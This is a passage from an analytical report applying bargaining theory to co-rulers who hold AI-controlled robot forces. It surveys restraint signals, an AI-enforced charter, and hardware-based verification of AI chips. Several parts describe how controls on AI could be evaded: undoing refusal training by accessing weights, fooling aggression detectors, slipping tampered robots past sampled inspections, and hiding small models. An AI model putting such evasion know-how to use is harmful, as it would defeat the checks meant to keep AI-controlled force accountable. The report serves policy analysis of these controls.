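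The rulers also may not be calm even when a deal exists. With a split of 0.55 to 0.45 and costs of 0.3, A's payoffs are V = 0.55, F = 0.5, W = 0.25 and S = 0, and both rulers have a break-even probability of one sixth. For this peace to survive small doubts about the payoffs, each ruler's break-even probability has to exceed one half. That requires the fight to cost each of them more than 0.5, twice the cost needed for a deal to exist.

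### Promises about next year

A division that holds today may fail after one ruler grows stronger. Suppose the costs are again 0.3 each, and A's new robot factory will raise his chance of winning next year to 0.9 if he strikes first and 0.4 if B does. B could then expect only 0.3 from attacking, so A could make B accept a share barely above that, whereas B can expect 0.4 if he attacks now.

Suppose the costs and benefits of a war last as long as those of peace, and each year counts nine tenths as much as the one before. If B gets 0.45 this year and 0.3 in every later year, his weighted average is 0.315. Even if A gave him everything this year and 0.3 in every later year, the average would be only 0.37, so B would do better to attack.

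A could avoid the war by giving B 0.6 this year and 0.38 in every later year, which is worth just over 0.4 to B. A would gain from this too. But next year A can demand more, and B will give in because fighting would get him only 0.3. B knows this now, so he doesn't believe the promise.

This is a motive for a preventive attack, whereas the gunslingers fear an immediate one. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism drives both. In each case a ruler will soon have an advantage, from a factory or from drawing first, that he cannot commit to not using.

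Rulers can overcome this by changing the payoffs, changing what each believes about the other, or bringing in someone who can enforce the deal. Most of the proposals below concern states, and applying them to co-rulers is this report's extension.

### Padlocks, radar and hostages

Schelling recommended that a player weaken his own ability to surprise his opponent. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because only then can they do business. Similarly, a player who cannot make his own surprise attack less effective should pay to improve his opponent's warning system.

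In the running example, a surprise attack succeeds five times in six, and both rulers' break-even probabilities are one third. Suppose A moves his drones an hour's flight from B's headquarters and buys B a good radar, so that A's own surprise attack would succeed only two times in three. A's F falls from 8 to 6 and B's S rises from 0 to 2. Although B has done nothing, both break-even probabilities rise to one half, because A has less to gain from attacking and B has less to fear from waiting.

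It is hard to see whether A has really done this. Schelling pointed out that the reliability of a warning system depends partly on how long its owner is willing to wait before acting, which an inspector cannot see. The victim of a broken agreement also cannot sue for damages, because the first sign of a breach may be the war itself. Schelling therefore preferred changes to the equipment, which are easier to see. AI-controlled force makes even these changes less dependable, because A can fly the drones back overnight or remove a limit on their range by changing a few lines of software.

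Giving B better radar can also do harm. Schelling warned that some improvements in warning lead a player to accept more false alarms, which would make B more dangerous. And if there is a third ruler, A may not want to be slower to shoot because, as Schelling observed, a player has less incentive to relax its guard towards one player when others may attack.

A more direct remedy for co-rulers, modeled on the padlocks, is to keep the robots in depots that open only with several rulers' keys. This would lower F, because nobody could attack alone with those robots. But if any two of three rulers' keys are enough, two rulers can open the depot and remove the third. If all three keys are necessary, one ruler can stop the others from using the robots to resist a foreign invasion. The depot also doesn't protect anyone from robots that a ruler keeps elsewhere.

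Schelling described the balance of nuclear terror as a modern version of exchanging hostages. He thought that in a lawless world, hostages might be the only way for partners who distrust each other to strike a bargain. Suppose A's children live in B's part of the city, and A would lose 3 if B's guards killed them after an attack by A. A's F then falls from 8 to 5, his W falls from 4 to 1, and his break-even probability rises from one third to five sixths. The arrangement fails if A can free the children during the attack, if the guards stop obeying once B is dead, or if A cares less about his children than B assumed.

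### Signals that a dangerous ruler would not send

A peaceful ruler may instead try to change what his colleague believes about him. Talk alone does this only in special cases, so he may have to take a risk. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) found that trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

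An invented example shows why willingness to take risks matters. Suppose A and B are about to fight, and the fight would be worth 4 to A. A can try to prevent it by publicly scrapping the drones closest to B's headquarters. B may take advantage by attacking, which leaves A with 0. Otherwise they keep the peace.

If A is peaceful, he values joint rule at 10, so he will scrap the drones if the chance that B exploits him is below 60%. If A hates sharing power, he values joint rule at only 5, and he couldn't do better by attacking later without the drones, so he will scrap them only if that chance is below 20%. At 40%, only a peaceful A would scrap the drones, so B can safely conclude from seeing him do it that he is peaceful. At 10% both types would scrap them and B would learn nothing, while at 70% neither would.

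Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute about whether such signals are available. Pessimists argue that states have to make worst-case assumptions, which leads to conflict even between harmless ones. Optimists argue that harmless states should always be able to find a signal that takes enough sacrifice to be believed but not too much to risk. In the example, the optimists are right as long as a dangerous A has no secret reserve. If he has one, and could use it against a trusting B for a payoff of 9, he will make the gesture at any risk below 56%. That is nearly the same limit as for a peaceful ruler, so B learns almost nothing from the gesture.

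A signal aimed at one ruler also reaches the others. If ruler A scraps drones to reassure ruler B, ruler C learns that A is easier to attack.

### A ruler who is about to become much stronger

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case in which the United States seems about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest thought it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but rivals who believed in it might attack before the United States acquired it. The paper examines how the United States could show that it would not use the advantage.

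Suppose A is the ruler who will soon have such an advantage. Next year, attacking B will be worth 15 to him and joint rule will still be worth 10. He can try to reassure B in four ways. Patell and Guest distinguish them by when the signaller bears a loss and whether that loss depends on what the signaller does.

| Signal | Example among co-rulers | When A pays | Does it restrain him next year? |
|---|---|---|---|
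| Sunk cost | He builds a hospital in B's province | Now, whatever he does later | No |
| Instalment cost | He pays for the hospital's upkeep | Every year, whatever he does | No |
| Tying hands | He swears in public never to attack | Only if he attacks | If breaking the oath costs him more than 5 |
| Reducible cost | He deposits treasure abroad and loses it if he attacks | Now, but he recovers it by keeping the peace | If the treasure is worth more than 5 |

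If the hospital costs 3, A gets 12 from attacking and 7 from peace, so he still gains 5 by attacking. An aggressive ruler will gladly pay for the hospital because it gives him the year he needs. He has more reason to pay than a peaceful ruler, since he expects more from the delay. With a treasure worth 6 instead, A gets 9 from attacking and 10 from peace, so he does better by keeping the peace.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why even the better signals may fail. First, the signaller's power shifts. Wealth that seems enormous today may be trivial to someone whose AI has made him rich, and a ruler who no longer needs anyone's approval won't mind having broken an oath. A co-ruler with AI-controlled force has even less reason to mind, because he needs few soldiers or officials who might think less of him. Second, a ruler who is sincere today could find the temptation too strong when attacking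 is easy.

Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that AI would not make plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. They also suggest housing computer chips in a country that could seize or destroy them, while their owner goes on using them remotely. This avoids setting a date for returning the deposit, after which the owner would be free to attack. In the case of A and B, A's AI systems could run on computers in C's district. But A might retake the computers during his attack, or give his robots enough computing power of their own to do without them. C might also switch the computers off at a time that suits C.

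The paper's more ambitious proposals would make an attack physically difficult. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. If A had only weapons of this kind, his F would drop below V and B would have little to fear from waiting. But the weapon would have to recognise aggression correctly, and A would want to fool it into firing while B would want to fool it into staying idle. Each ruler would also have an incentive to negotiate for a test of aggression that he secretly knows how to fool. A rule that keeps a drone outside B's district is easier to enforce, because the drone only has to detect its own location.

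With automatic degradation, A's own data centres or weapons would lock if sensors detected that he had struck first. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Among co-rulers, C could abuse such a mechanism by faking evidence that A had attacked, which would disarm A just as C moved against him.

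Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain the advantage is coming, but more feasible if they are unsure. B can hold back without proof that A is harmless, as long as he thinks the chance that A will attack is below his own break-even probability.

### One sovereign

Hobbes would have advised the rulers to stop sharing power. He allowed that an assembly such as theirs could be sovereign, but he preferred a monarch because the members of an assembly can disagree with one another to the point of civil war.

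If two of the three rulers gave up their forces and submitted to the third, this would remove the fear of surprise attack among them, but the two would have to consider what the third would do to them afterwards. Suppose A thinks that if he submits to B, there is a 70% chance that B will let him live comfortably, which is worth 6, and a 30% chance that B will kill him, which is worth 0. Submission is then worth 4.2. Joint rule is worth 10 if peace lasts and 4 if it ends in an open fight. Even if A thinks a fight is 90% likely, joint rule is worth 4.6, so he prefers it. He would submit only if he thought a fight was more than about 97% likely.

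If A could be certain of a comfortable life worth 8, he would submit as soon as he thought war was more than one third likely. So the main obstacle is that B, once sovereign, can't bind himself to treat A well. Hobbes's solution removes the commitment problem between the rulers but leaves their subjects facing the same problem with the sovereign, and two of the three rulers would become subjects. Fearon's sheriff has this problem too, since a sheriff strong enough to stop any of the three could also rob them.

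### A charter that AI systems enforce

An AI system might be able to enforce an agreement between rulers without having ambitions of its own. In an explicitly speculative passage, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them, then arm those systems to enforce the compromise. The ability to build AI with any chosen goal could thus solve commitment problems.

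In a version for co-rulers, A, B and C would write a charter and give AI systems the weapons to enforce it. This lowers F, because anyone who attacks has to defeat the enforcer too. Suppose the enforcer overthrows an attacker half the time, leaving him with a payoff of −2. F then falls from 8 to 3, and the break-even probability rises from one third to 64%, even if the enforcer never saves the victim.

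The same report describes how such an institution could stay faithful to its charter for a very long time. It could store many copies of the original AI systems and, when something unforeseen happened, start a fresh copy and ask how the founders would have wanted the charter applied. It could also give the question to several copies with different experience and take a majority vote. If it had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent them from building rival forces.

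All of this assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person and that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. The report acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to ensure the second condition. Patell and Guest wrote in 2026 that making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests was still an unsolved technical problem.

The charter would be hard to write because its definitions could miss the danger. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 American bill on war powers, which covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An hour-long attack by robots might not have counted.

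The rulers would also have to decide who can amend the charter. If two out of three can, they can rewrite it to exclude the third, which is the same purge by legal means. If all three have to agree, any one of them can block the correction of a serious mistake. A fixed expiry date keeps a mistake from becoming permanent but makes the charter's last months dangerous, as any known end to joint rule does. The rulers could reduce that danger by renewing the charter well before it expires.

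Forethought notes that an institution doesn't have to be perfectly stable at first and can become more stable over time. The rulers could likewise disarm in stages, each handing over a tenth of their robots at a time and checking the others' deliveries before the next round. No ruler would then be exposed by disarming far ahead of the others, but one with a hidden reserve would gain a larger advantage with every round as the declared forces shrank.

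A charter that works would also protect the rulers from everyone else. Forethought argues that an institution of this sort could not be overthrown, because it wouldn't need the population's cooperation for anything essential. Its designers could still let people change it by voting, but co-rulers who mainly feared each other would have little reason to do so.

### Can a ruler check that his rival's AI obeys the agreement?

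At present, B could check some facts about A's machines, but not the facts that matter most. According to Patell and Guest, B has to know both that the AI systems A has shown him cannot or will not help to attack him and that A has no other AI systems.

Testing a known system doesn't settle the first claim, because A could change the system after the test. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. So B needs to know which model A's robots are currently running.

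Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each AI chip a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could verify claims about what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it may do. Because whoever designs the processor might hide a flaw in it, they suggest that rival blocs design it together and justify every choice to each other, or that each bloc supply its own processor and the device lock if the two disagree. They also suggest that each side build the protective case for the other's chips, since the builder would want a case that the other side couldn't open. They advise against doing the same with the processor, because a hidden flaw might let its maker switch off the other side's chips.

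They would also test a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. That may be enough to deter a state that needs many chips to secretly train a powerful model. But A might need only 100 compromised robots to kill B, and the inspectors would have less than a 10% chance of catching any of them. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A is honest and that he has tampered with 100 robots to attack. If the tests find nothing, B's suspicion falls only from 50% to about 47%, still well above the break-even probability of one third. If the inspectors test 3% of the robots instead, they have about a 95% chance of catching the tampering, and a clean result lowers B's suspicion to about 5%.

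Inspection can also help the inspector attack. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake. They would have had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Likewise, if A lets B's inspectors into his depots, they learn where his robots are and how to disable them, which raises B's F. A neutral body could carry out the inspections and report only whether it found a violation, but then all the rulers would have to trust it.

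The second claim, that A has no hidden systems, is harder to check. Patell and Guest think checking this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Aarne and Petrie would register chip factories and data centres. They accept that small amounts of computing power would escape, because the models that worry them need a great deal. But an assassination may need only a few drones and a model small enough to run on them, and A could hide both in a garage.
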